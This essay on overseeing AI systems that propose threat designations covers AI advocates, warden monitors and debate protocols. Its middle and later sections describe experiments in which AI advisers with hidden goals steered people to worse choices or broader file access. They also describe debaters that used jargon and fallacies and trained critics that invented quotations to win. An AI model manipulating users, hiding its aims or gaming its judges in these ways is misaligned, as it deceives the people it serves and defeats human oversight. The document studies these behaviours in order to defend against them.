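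In the office's first ten years, roughly seven in ten of the requests it completed ended in removal, and the committee never overturned a recommendation to remove a name. The best-known person to benefit was Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the committee removed in 2012 after 11 years on the list. The removal rate doesn't show what share of the people on the list were innocent, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply and the Ombudsperson asks whether the listing is justified today. Someone who financed terrorists in 2001 and then stopped can therefore succeed.

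The weakest part of the arrangement is the Ombudsperson's access to evidence. The Ombudsperson cannot compel governments to hand over intelligence and has agreements on secret material with only some of them. But a state that withholds the evidence behind a listing risks losing the listing, because a case the Ombudsperson cannot see does not count as a credible basis. This risk partly makes up for the lack of a power to demand documents.

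But the person never sees the secret material. In 2013 the European Union's highest court held, in a case Kadi had brought, that the procedure did not provide effective judicial protection. The procedure also begins only after the listing, when the accounts are already frozen. In 2024 the council extended the office's mandate for three more years, but the mandate still covers only this one sanctions list.

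### What an AI advocate would need

An AI arguing against designation could do some things no human lawyer has managed in these hearings, but only if its operators give it access to the underlying record, contact with the accused where possible, enough time, and influence over the outcome.

An advocate restricted to the Page application could have said that Steele's claims were second-hand, but a careful judge could see that anyway. The useful facts were in the FBI's case files and at the CIA. An AI advocate would therefore need to search the proposer's records and other agencies' records itself. It could also do deliberately what happened by luck with the forged passport, by searching every pair of evidence files for one phone or passport that the two files assign to different people. A set of 1,000 files contains 499,500 pairs, which is far too many for any lawyer to compare, but software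 could check them all.

Agencies will resist giving an advocate system access to everything, because that access would make it a tempting target for spies. One compromise is to run the system inside the agency's own secure network and let it send material only to the authorizer.

The advocate should also see a log of the proposer's searches, with "search" defined broadly enough to include filtering earlier results. From 2014 the FBI's main system for surveillance data had a filter that let analysts pick one participant from a set of results and read that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a new search, so the system did not record each use. According to PCLOB, a Justice Department review of a field office first questioned this in August 2024. PCLOB thinks the harm to privacy was probably minimal because the filter mostly narrowed results that analysts already had. The IBTimes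 UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* says the surveillance court reportedly objected to search filters again in March 2026. An advocate relying on a log that left out filter use would not know whose messages analysts had singled out.

Contact with the accused is harder to arrange, but an AI has an advantage here. A human special advocate who has read the secret evidence might reveal it with a single question. An agency could instead use two copies of an AI. The first, which has seen nothing secret, would interview each person at length, asking everyone the same several hundred questions about a full year of travel, work, phones and acquaintances. The second would have the secret evidence and read the answers, but could not send anything back. A man accused of being in Leeds on 4 May, when he was in hospital, would mention the hospital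 stay without learning why it mattered. No legal aid budget would cover barristers doing this for 5,000 people, but an AI could do it cheaply.

The method has limits. The second copy would risk revealing the secret if it asked a follow-up question, unless a judge had approved the wording. Some people would lie, so someone would have to check their answers against the hospital's records. Others would refuse to tell a government machine about a year of their lives, and the agency should not hold the refusal against them.

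Some designations, such as those for a wiretap or an airstrike, rule out interviewing the target first. For the repair yard, the nearest substitute would be to question people who know the town, or to look for evidence that the owner would produce if he could be asked, such as a business licence or customers at noon. That will miss some innocent explanations, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for a strike than for a decision that the person can contest.

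An AI can read the 388 discarded items about the yard in minutes. It needs most of its time to wait for a drone to film the customers at noon, a clerk to find the licence, and a hospital to answer its phone. The Ombudsperson's six months would suit a sanctions list or a deportation, where a delay of weeks usually does the government little harm. The strike on the yard had a six-hour limit, which the proposer had recommended. An advocate should be able to challenge the deadline as well as the evidence, because otherwise the proposer can limit how much gets checked.

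The hardest condition to get right is how much the advocate affects the outcome. If the authorizer is free to ignore the advocate, the advocate may change nothing, just as the State Department's written doubts about Rümeysa Öztürk did not save her visa. The UN solved this with its default, but it gave that power to a neutral investigator who also recommends that people stay on the list. An AI advocate argues against every designation, including correct ones, so if each objection blocked a designation, nobody would be designated and authorizers would soon find a way around it.

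A workable rule would let the advocate object to anything, but would pause a designation only when the advocate produced a specific fact that someone could check, such as the CIA's record of its contacts with Page. A second official, who had not seen the proposer's recommendation, would then decide whether that fact undermined the case. If the official decided that it did, the designation would lapse unless the authorizer overruled the finding in writing. This would take one more official's time, but only in cases where the advocate had found something.

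Agencies would also have to report on whether the advocate's working conditions stayed adequate. When 25 British special advocates stopped taking cases because they thought their support had become inadequate, ministers responded within weeks to a review they had left unanswered for 18 months. An AI advocate would keep writing objections even with half the records missing and ten minutes for each case, and the agency could cite those objections as proof that somebody had argued the other side. An outside inspector should therefore publish each year which records the advocate could search, how long it had, and how many designations its objections stopped.

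## The warden experiment: a second AI that warns the decider

A second reviewer, unlike an advocate against designation, can stay silent about a sound proposal. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested an AI in this role with 120 people. An AI adviser with a hidden goal steered people to its target choice 65.4% of the time. When a second AI, which the researchers call a warden, read the conversation and privately warned the person, the figure fell to 30.4%. The warden also reduced the share of people with an honest adviser who made the right choice, by 8.6 percentage points.

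### Four decisions

Each participant made four decisions and discussed each one with an AI for 9 to 11 turns. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI was honest. In the other two it pursued a goal that it did not disclose. The warden reduced its success by different amounts:

- Investment: the participant chose one of three funds with known odds and fees, and the AI pushed a worse fund that paid it a high fee. Steering fell by 45 points.
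- File access: a coding assistant setting up a website tried to get access to the participant's whole home directory. Steering fell by 39 points.
- Board pitch: the participant chose between a safe and a bold business plan, and the AI pushed the bold one although the data suggested it might pay less. Steering fell by 38 points.
- Hiring: the participant chose between two candidates after reading their profiles, and the AI pushed the weaker one. Steering fell by 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

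The warden could read the messages but not the adviser's private reasoning, and it could not block anything. After each turn it either stayed silent or sent the participant a short note with a risk level and one concrete suggestion. It was instructed to look for false urgency, impersonated authority, guilt, pressure that grew after a refusal, and attempts to bypass procedures, but to ignore routine requests and not to speculate. The warden was an ordinary commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and was weaker than the adviser, Gemini 3 Flash.

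The sample notes that Wachowiak and colleagues published suggest why hiring was hardest. In the investment task, the warden told a participant to stick to their own calculation of the expected return. In the file task, it pointed out that a website project does not need someone's entire home directory. Both notes gave the participant a fact that settled the question. In the hiring task, the warden complained of "fear-mongering" and missing evidence. This told the participant that the adviser was pushy, but not which candidate was better.

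Similarly, honest advisers had trouble in the hiring task because the warden often mistook discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. When one honest adviser raised doubts about a candidate the participant preferred, the warden warned that the adviser was trying to overturn the decision, although a good adviser should raise such doubts. The warden also undermined honest investment advice by treating an interest in average returns as suspicious. The warden did less harm in the file task, because most people who refused a justified request offered something narrower, such as uploading a single file. In the board pitch, it moved people with honest advisers towards the better choice.

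Only about 60 people faced a dishonest adviser in each task, so the gap between hiring and the other tasks may be partly due to chance. If the gap is real, it matters for threat designations, which probably resemble hiring more than investment. An authorizer usually has to weigh mixed evidence about a person without a formula for the answer.

### Weaker wardens in simulation

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios, with language models in place of the human participants. The dishonest adviser succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. The warden also lowered honest advisers' success rate by 14.8 percentage points, a larger drop than with human participants.

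The simulations also tested how capable a warden has to be. Within each of seven model families, the strongest model played the adviser and the weakest played the person being advised. A warden no more capable than the model it was protecting reduced steering from 34.7% to 13.5%. A mid-range warden reduced it to 12.8%, and one that used the same model as the adviser reduced it to 10.8%. The weakest warden's result is encouraging for an agency whose proposer is more capable than any reviewer it can afford or trust.

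However, the simulated decision-makers followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did in most of the tasks both groups faced. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore recommend the simulations for comparing wardens, not for predicting how people will behave. In one such comparison, the dishonest adviser's success rate was 23 points higher when the warden could send only a fixed notice of risk than when it could explain its concern. Simply telling the decision-maker to be sceptical worked fairly well, although several wardens did better.

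### Why a label did less

A warning label would cost less than a second AI. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested such a label with 2,012 people who each chose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

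| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide the fact | 40.7% | 9.5% |

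The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a person named as promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most people scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the unlabelled persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Given the size of the groups, the true reduction is unlikely to be more than about 12 points, far below the warden's 35-point reduction. The two results are only loosely comparable, because choosing a novel is a matter of taste, while the warden's tasks had better and worse answers.

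Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not apply them to what the chatbot said. The label marked a book as sponsored, while the chatbot's argument for it still read like impartial advice. A banner saying that an AI prepared the evidence file would probably have the same weakness. It would also appear on every file, so it could not help an authorizer tell a bad file from a good one.

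The two strongest predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average when the chatbot persuaded openly. These are correlations, since the chatbots chose their own methods. A proposer required to list rival explanations in a threat designation could play them down in the same way, with a vivid paragraph for "militia truck park" and one dull line for "town garage". A simple program could at least flag the difference in length.

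Warnings about particular messages can work much better than a general label if they are accurate. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw tags on manipulative messages, with explanations of the tactic and the aim behind it. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim without the tags and 3.3 points with them.

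But the tags came from the manipulative AI's own plan, which an authorizer would not have. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its agreement with two human coders was barely better than chance, and the coders agreed only moderately with each other. The warden may have had an easier job, because it only had to prompt people to look again at facts they already had, not pick the right tactic from a list of 17. The experiment also had no honest adviser, so it did not measure how much good advice the tags would have undermined.

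### How common must manipulation be?

Suppose an authorizer receives 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are manipulative. At the rates in the human experiment, she would accept about 33 of the 50 without a warden and 15 with one, so the warden would prevent about 18 wrong acceptances. It would also lead her to wrongly reject about 82 more of the 950 honest proposals. If both mistakes are equally bad, she is better off without the warden. If 300 of the 1,000 were manipulative, the warden would prevent 105 wrong acceptances and cause 60 wrong rejections, so she would be better off with it.

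In general, let *m* be the share of proposals that are manipulative, and let *c* be how many wrong rejections are as bad as one wrong acceptance. The warden pays off when

35.0 × *m* × *c* > 8.6 × (1 − *m*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *m* has to be more than 8.6/43.6, or about 20%. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad, *m* has to be more than 8.6/358.6, or about 2.4%. Ten is the ratio in the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

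| Effects assumed | Break-even share, equal costs | Break-even share, wrong acceptance ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four human tasks | 20% | 2.4% |
| Hiring task only | at least 31% | at least 4.3% |
| Simulations | 40% | 6.2% |

The hiring figures are minimums because they use the average loss of 8.6 points for honest advice, and the loss in hiring was larger.

The calculation assumes that every manipulative proposal is wrong and every honest one is right. Honest proposals can be wrong too, as at Minab, and a warden that made people hesitate might stop some of them, making it more valuable than calculated. But a manipulative proposer may sometimes have identified a real threat.

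It also counts every right choice lost with an honest adviser as a wrong rejection, which overstates the harm in the file task. It ignores the time an authorizer spends reading warnings. The 8.6-point loss is uncertain because it comes from about 240 decisions. If the true loss were 15 points, the equal-cost threshold would be 30%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the warden has the same effect however rare manipulation is. Half the conversations in the experiment were manipulative. Suppose a warden objects to 70% of manipulative proposals and 20% of honest ones. If half of all proposals are manipulative, 78% of its objections are justified. If only 2.4% are manipulative, about one objection in 13 is justified, and an authorizer who discovers this will probably stop reading them. If she ignores justified and unjustified objections alike, the warden's benefit and harm both shrink until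 it is useless rather than harmful. So the 2.4% threshold is a reason to try a reviewer for strikes, but it doesn't show that authorizers would keep listening to one.

### From job candidates to threat files

Participants in the experiment had read the important facts, which were the candidates' profiles and the funds' odds, and the warden helped them hold on to what they knew. The colonel in the repair yard example, however, has never seen the intercepted call about the ambulance's gearbox. A warden that read her exchange with the proposer could point out that the system gave no evidence for its claim that civilian trucks would not come at night, but it could not tell her about the call, because nobody mentioned it.

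Military work would also set off false alarms, because the warden looks for urgency, appeals to authority and pressure, all of which are normal in a headquarters. A real six-hour deadline and an invented one look the same in a conversation, so the warden would have to check where the trucks are to tell them apart.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes the AI that reviews every internal code change at OpenAI. A reviewer that could read the whole code repository did significantly better than one that saw only the proposed change. For a threat designation, the equivalent of the repository is the underlying record, and a reviewer, like an advocate, would have to do its own search of that record.

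The participants were also unlike authorizers because they were members of the public, 30 years old on average, whose choices had no real consequences. Trained officers might be harder to steer, so a warden would help less. If a proposer could steer them only 30% of the time, and a warden reduced that by the same proportion, the gain would be 16 points. The break-even share would then be 35% with equal costs and about 5% with a tenfold cost. Officers might also discount the warden's advice, since Israeli soldiers were less willing to approve strikes on a machine's information than on a human's. An officer who approves names in 20 seconds has no conversation for a warden to read.

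A proposer could also learn to avoid the phrases that trigger warnings if developers trained it on approvals while a warden watched. The dishonest adviser's standard instructions did not mention a warden. The chatbots that Salvi and colleagues told to hide their intent still doubled the rate of sponsored choices, and only 14.6% of people noticed any bias. An agency should test its reviewer against a proposer told to hide its intent.

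### Can the same model review itself?

In the simulations, the most effective warden used the same model as the dishonest adviser. A copy may be good at recognising tricks that it would use itself, but it would probably miss honest mistakes. If a model wrongly identifies weapons in a blurred image, a second copy will probably make the same error.

Using another company's model helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An agency that buys the two best models available may therefore get less independence than if it bought two less capable ones.

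*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much a different reviewer helps, using 30 pieces of code and text that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a strong outside model caught 56.7%. But two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. A lightweight outside model did no better than the original one. Song worked alone and had to discard some records of doubtful origin, which makes the exact figures less certain.

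The lightweight model's result seems to conflict with the simulations, in which weak wardens were nearly as good as strong ones. This is probably because noticing pressure in a conversation is easier than finding a mistake in someone's work. A weak reviewer may therefore be good enough to catch persuasion but not to check whether the evidence supports a designation.

A human reviewer adds more variety than a second AI does. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. An agency that can assign two reviewers to each file should probably use one human and one AI.

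### Designing the reviewer

A reviewer that objects to everything is no more useful than a banner on every file. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that users bypass a noisy system, so it chose to have its code reviewer miss somewhat more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms. An agency could easily do the same with a warden by showing the authorizer only the high-risk notes and keeping the medium-risk ones for auditors. In the simulations, the warden sent high-risk notes more than twice as often when the adviser was dishonest, but it sent medium-risk notes less often, so a medium-risk note was, if anything, a sign that the adviser was honest.

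Making people respond to warnings may not help. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI that sometimes manipulated them. Without help, people followed 71.7% of its slanted suggestions. They followed 53.7% when a separate AI showed brief warnings that they could dismiss, and 63.0% when they had to write a reply to each warning. The 63.0% figure was not reliably different from either of the others, but with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Requiring a commander to give written reasons for overriding an objection still makes sense for accountability, but an agency should not assume that it improves the decision.

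People who saw the dismissable warnings received about 13 alerts each, about four of them where the script contained no manipulation. The warnings changed people's choices but did not increase their reported awareness of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that such a monitor is a second persuader, and call for independent audits of it. An authorizer who rejects whatever the warden flags still has automation bias, but towards the warden instead of the first AI.

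Auditors could take closed cases in which investigators have established the truth, remove one decisive exculpatory item from half of the files, and compare how often the reviewer objects to each half. A reviewer that sees only the conversation will probably object equally often to both, while one that searches the record should object more often to the altered files. An agency could also put some altered files into the authorizers' normal queue, so they see justified objections often enough to keep reading them. Someone would have to make sure approving a test file could never lead to a strike or an arrest.

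Rewarding the reviewer for every proposal it stops may teach it to exaggerate doubts. Developers should instead score its objections against what investigators later find, and also reward it for raising no objection to a sound case.

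## Debate experiments: an AI advocate on each side

In a debate, each AI makes its own case, whereas a reviewer like the warden only comments on the proposer's. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1% of the time after two AIs argued opposite sides, compared with 60.0% after a single AI argued that the claim was true or that it was false. Some later experiments found smaller gains or none, and the reasons matter for designing an advocate against designation.

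### How debate and consultancy work

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical design. A judge reads two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic airliners, picks the one that seems true, and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of the same AI model then defend one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. They write at the same time, so neither sees the other's latest argument until the next round. The judge reads the exchange and chooses again.

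A consultancy has only one AI, the consultant. The researchers assign it a statement, which is true half the time. The consultant tries to persuade the judge, who can ask questions, and after three rounds the judge chooses.

An authorizer who reads a proposer's file and questions the system about it is taking part in a consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, say the same of anyone who must decide whether to accept one model's answer. The main difference from experiments that assign the consultant's answer at random is that a proposer picks the people it classifies as threats. It should therefore be right more often than a consultant that has to defend a false statement half the time. When the AI picks its own answer, researchers call the setup open consultancy.

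Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They expected that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read. Many of the errors in their consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the text from judges and found that debates between strong AI models helped weaker judges. They also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

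### Three experiments with human judges

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The participants judged claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o filled every AI role and had reference sources to cite. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies.

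The consultancy average combines two very different results. Judges ended with the correct answer 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. About half of the judges who started with the correct answer gave it up after a consultant argued against it.

Suppose that judges behaved this way with 1,000 proposed designations, 800 sound and 200 unsound. With the proposer alone, they would approve about 672 of the sound ones and 125 of the unsound ones. If debate made them right 70.1% of the time on both kinds, they would approve about 561 sound designations and 60 unsound ones. Debate would roughly halve wrongful approvals, but judges would make more mistakes overall. It would be worthwhile if a wrongful approval is at least 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

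In the first study of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people discuss questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with an older OpenAI model. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their final answers were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the other half, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone was 75% accurate.

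Reading both sides helped people when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. It made people more cautious about the model's answer in general. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about three, while people who did not read both sides multiplied them by about five.

In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its details. Paying some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI's answer and were about as accurate as everyone else (73%). An authorizer who reads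 the proposal first and then looks for confirmation could misuse an independent evidence pipeline in the same way.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people, roughly a hundred in each of five conditions. They chose scientific and technical topics that few people know well, and about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

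| Subject | After one AI's case | After arguments for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 60.0% (from 61.4%) | 70.1% (from 63.2%) |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | 48.8% (from 51.3%) | 57.6% (from 41.3%) |
| Law, medicine and Lojban | 69% | 73% |

The debate group in Carro and colleagues' experiment started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could be due to chance with groups of this size. The debate judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would be wrong half the time. Debate helped them, but one such judgment is not reliable enough to justify approving a strike.

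Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped their judges and counted each group's majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score of any method they tried with people. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing. An agency could therefore ask three authorizers to read the same debate separately and submit their votes before discussing it.

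An individual judge's confidence also helped predict whether the judge was right. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. An authorizer who is still unsure after hearing both sides should usually wait for more evidence.

### Why the results differ

Part of debate's early success came from giving judges information they could not otherwise get. In the experiments where judges could not see the text, any genuine quotation was new evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. If the advocate has read the underlying record, this is encouraging for threat designations, because the authorizer usually has not read it.

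Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge could see everything, using AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One AI proposed an answer and a critic said whether it was right. The critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge mostly summarised its claims. An authorizer who notes the advocate's statement as one more opinion, without checking it, would probably gain as little.

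Judges' prior beliefs also matter. Carro and colleagues ran their debates with AI judges too, which could already answer many of the questions correctly and so had less room to improve. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance, and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. Newer models may judge better, but an agency that wants to save time by having a cheap model judge the debates should test that model first.

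The experiments also differ in whether the judge knows which answer the AI would give by default. Carro and colleagues, like Rahman and colleagues, assigned the sides, so the judges had no reason to trust one debater more than the other. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew the model's own answer and that it was usually right, so they could reasonably defer to it, and they would have scored 75% by doing so.

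Like the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study, an authorizer always knows what the AI recommends, because the proposal itself reveals it. Hiding the recommendation would not help much, since nobody opens a designation file on a person the system has cleared. The agency could still have her choose between rival accounts, as Talbert proposes, with both in the same format. It could also mix in some cases the system had rejected, so that she could infer less from the existence of a file.

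### Arguments too complex to check

A debater with a bad case can hide the flaw in an argument so long that neither the opponent nor the judge can find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. For example, a proposer might claim that its analysis of 40,000 phone calls places a man at the centre of an armed group. The opposing advocate may suspect an error but be unable to say where it is.

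One approach is to make the debaters split a large claim into smaller ones until the judge can check a piece directly. A dishonest debater may then choose pieces that are impossible to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate meant to reduce this risk. The paper is theoretical, so an agency cannot learn from it how well human officials would judge such debates.

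Zhang and colleagues suggest small, random checks. In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether an AI's schedule has any clashes. The organiser compares a random few entries with the fixed records instead of reading the AI's whole argument. The AI cannot influence which entries are checked, so each check has a known chance of exposing a clash.

For the phone analysis, a clerk could trace 20 of the 500 links the system drew between people. If 50 of the links are wrong, the clerk has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only five are wrong, the chance falls to about 19%. The advocate should therefore also name the few links the case depends on, and the clerk should check all of them.

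Every check also gives a sound case another chance to fail. If the clerk wrongly fails 2% of sound links and one failure ends the case, 20 checks would end a third of all sound cases. Asking another clerk to repeat each failed check would reduce that to under 1%, as long as the two clerks' mistakes are unrelated.

### Tricks that work on judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to each read one AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use a trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

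Liu and colleagues kept only the altered debates that had swayed at least one AI judge in a preliminary test, so a trick chosen at random might have less effect. But a debater that has trained against a judge will also have kept the tricks that worked. Only 30% of the participants could identify the side using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other participants chose it 63% of the time.

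The debaters in that experiment were following instructions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows that such tricks can also emerge from training. The researchers trained an AI to solve mathematics problems and, in a separate role, to criticise its own solutions, while a weaker AI judged who had won. When the critic could write as much as it liked, it soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the critic began to invent quotations and put its accusations in capitals.

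Training without any critic was worse, however, because the solver learned to impersonate the judge and sound authoritative, and its accuracy fell as its rewards rose. With a critic limited to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was only about two points higher than without a critic, but accuracy did not collapse with further training. A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, though.

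Judges may also do better when they rely on physical evidence. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is a correlation, and some of the stories may simply have contained better physical evidence. Still, it is easy to list the documents and images before either side's argument about them.

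### Debaters who argue better for what they believe

An advocate has to argue against every designation, including those it would have proposed itself. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an earlier study, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions of four AI models on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They then had the models debate those questions before an AI judge, and the models were more persuasive when they defended a view they already held.

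An AI advocate that argues better for the side it believes helps authorizers reach the truth if its beliefs are usually correct. But if both the proposer and the advocate mistake an innocent person for a threat, that person would get the advocate's weakest defense when they need it most.

The study doesn't show how large this problem would be for designations, since its questions had no established right answers and its judge was not human. An AI evaluator also rated models' arguments as higher in quality when they went against the models' own beliefs, so an unconvinced advocate may still do good work. A business licence is equally persuasive whether or not the advocate who finds it is convinced. An agency can reduce the risk by using a different model for the advocate and having it search the record before it sees the proposer's reasoning.

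Auditors could also measure how much of the problem remains by testing the advocate on closed cases of people whom investigators later cleared. They would first ask it privately whether each person looked like a threat, then have it search for exculpatory evidence. If it finds fewer exculpatory items for the people it considered threats, it is not ready for use.

### A specification for the advocate

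The advocate needs the same access to the underlying record as the proposer, and the contact and time that special advocates in secret hearings have lacked. Both AIs should work from a copy of the record frozen at the same moment, so that the proposer cannot add an item after the advocate has finished searching. They should also have equal budgets for computing and for collecting new evidence. If the proposer had five drone flights over a site, the advocate should be able to order five at times it chooses.

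A simple program, separate from both AIs, should check every quotation against the record before the authorizer sees it and reject any that does not match. This would have stopped the invented quotations in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The program should also print the sentences immediately before and after each quotation, because a debater can mislead by quoting accurately but out of context. Because the program cannot check a paraphrase, the rules should require a quotation or an image for every fact that the debaters dispute.

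It is less clear who should speak first. Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when the accuser of the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories and kept the same order throughout each one, so the two in which the correct accuser spoke first may have been easier. The AI judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study favoured whoever spoke second. Because these results conflict, the safest arrangement is for both AIs to write their opening statements without seeing each other's. Software can then randomly choose which statement appears on the left of the page.

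One short reply from each side is probably enough. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. But Kenton and colleagues found that a further reply helped when the judge was weak, and an authorizer with little time and no technical training may count as a weak judge.

Training will shape the advocate more than its instructions will. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but rewarded them only when the solver lost. After training, those critics attacked and nitpicked just as much as critics told to argue against the solver. An agency that rewards its advocate for every designation it stops should expect similar behavior, so the trainers should score the advocate's objections against what investigators later find, as they would a second reviewer's.

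Neither the office that wants the designations nor the company that sells the proposer should do this training, because both benefit from a weak advocate. But the trainers need access to each new version of the proposer. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. An advocate that an agency buys once and never updates would probably fall behind the proposer in the same way.

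Finally, the specification should say that once the advocate has defeated a designation with a checked fact, the proposer needs new evidence to get another hearing. It should not be able to resubmit the same evidence in new words. If judges wrongly approve 30% of unsound cases, as in Rahman and colleagues' debates, a proposer that could try each case three times before independent judges would get 66% of its unsound cases approved.

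The agency should also correct the record that caused the mistake and search for other files that rely on it, so that one successful challenge by the advocate could protect several people.

### An invented case

Suppose an AI system proposes designating Harbour Relief, a charity in a port town, as a front for an armed group. The designation would freeze the charity's bank accounts. The proposer's opening statement makes three points. The charity paid $42,000 to a fuel company whose director is the brother of one of the group's commanders. The charity's van was parked near one of the group's depots on six nights. One of the charity's volunteers sent a message that read "the delivery for the boys is ready".

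Suppose 2% of the charities the system examines are fronts, and each of these three facts, as the proposer presents it, is four times as common among fronts as among genuine charities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the charity is a front rise from 1:49 to 64:49, a probability of about 57%. A finance official who requires a probability of at least 50% and reads only the proposer's statement would approve the designation.

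The advocate writes its opening statement at the same time. It has searched the whole record and found invoices showing that $31,000 of the money went to diesel for the charity's generators. The town's hospital buys its fuel from the same company, which is the only one in the district that sells it. The advocate also quotes a police report that found "no link to the group". The quotation program accepts the quote but also prints the rest of the sentence, which states that the police had checked only the charity's first year.

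Each side then reads the other's statement and replies. The proposer correctly points out that $11,000 of the payments has no invoice. The advocate answers that the charity runs a boys' home 200 metres from the depot, so the van had an ordinary reason to be there. The program has already printed the line before the volunteer's message, and that line is a list of shoe sizes.

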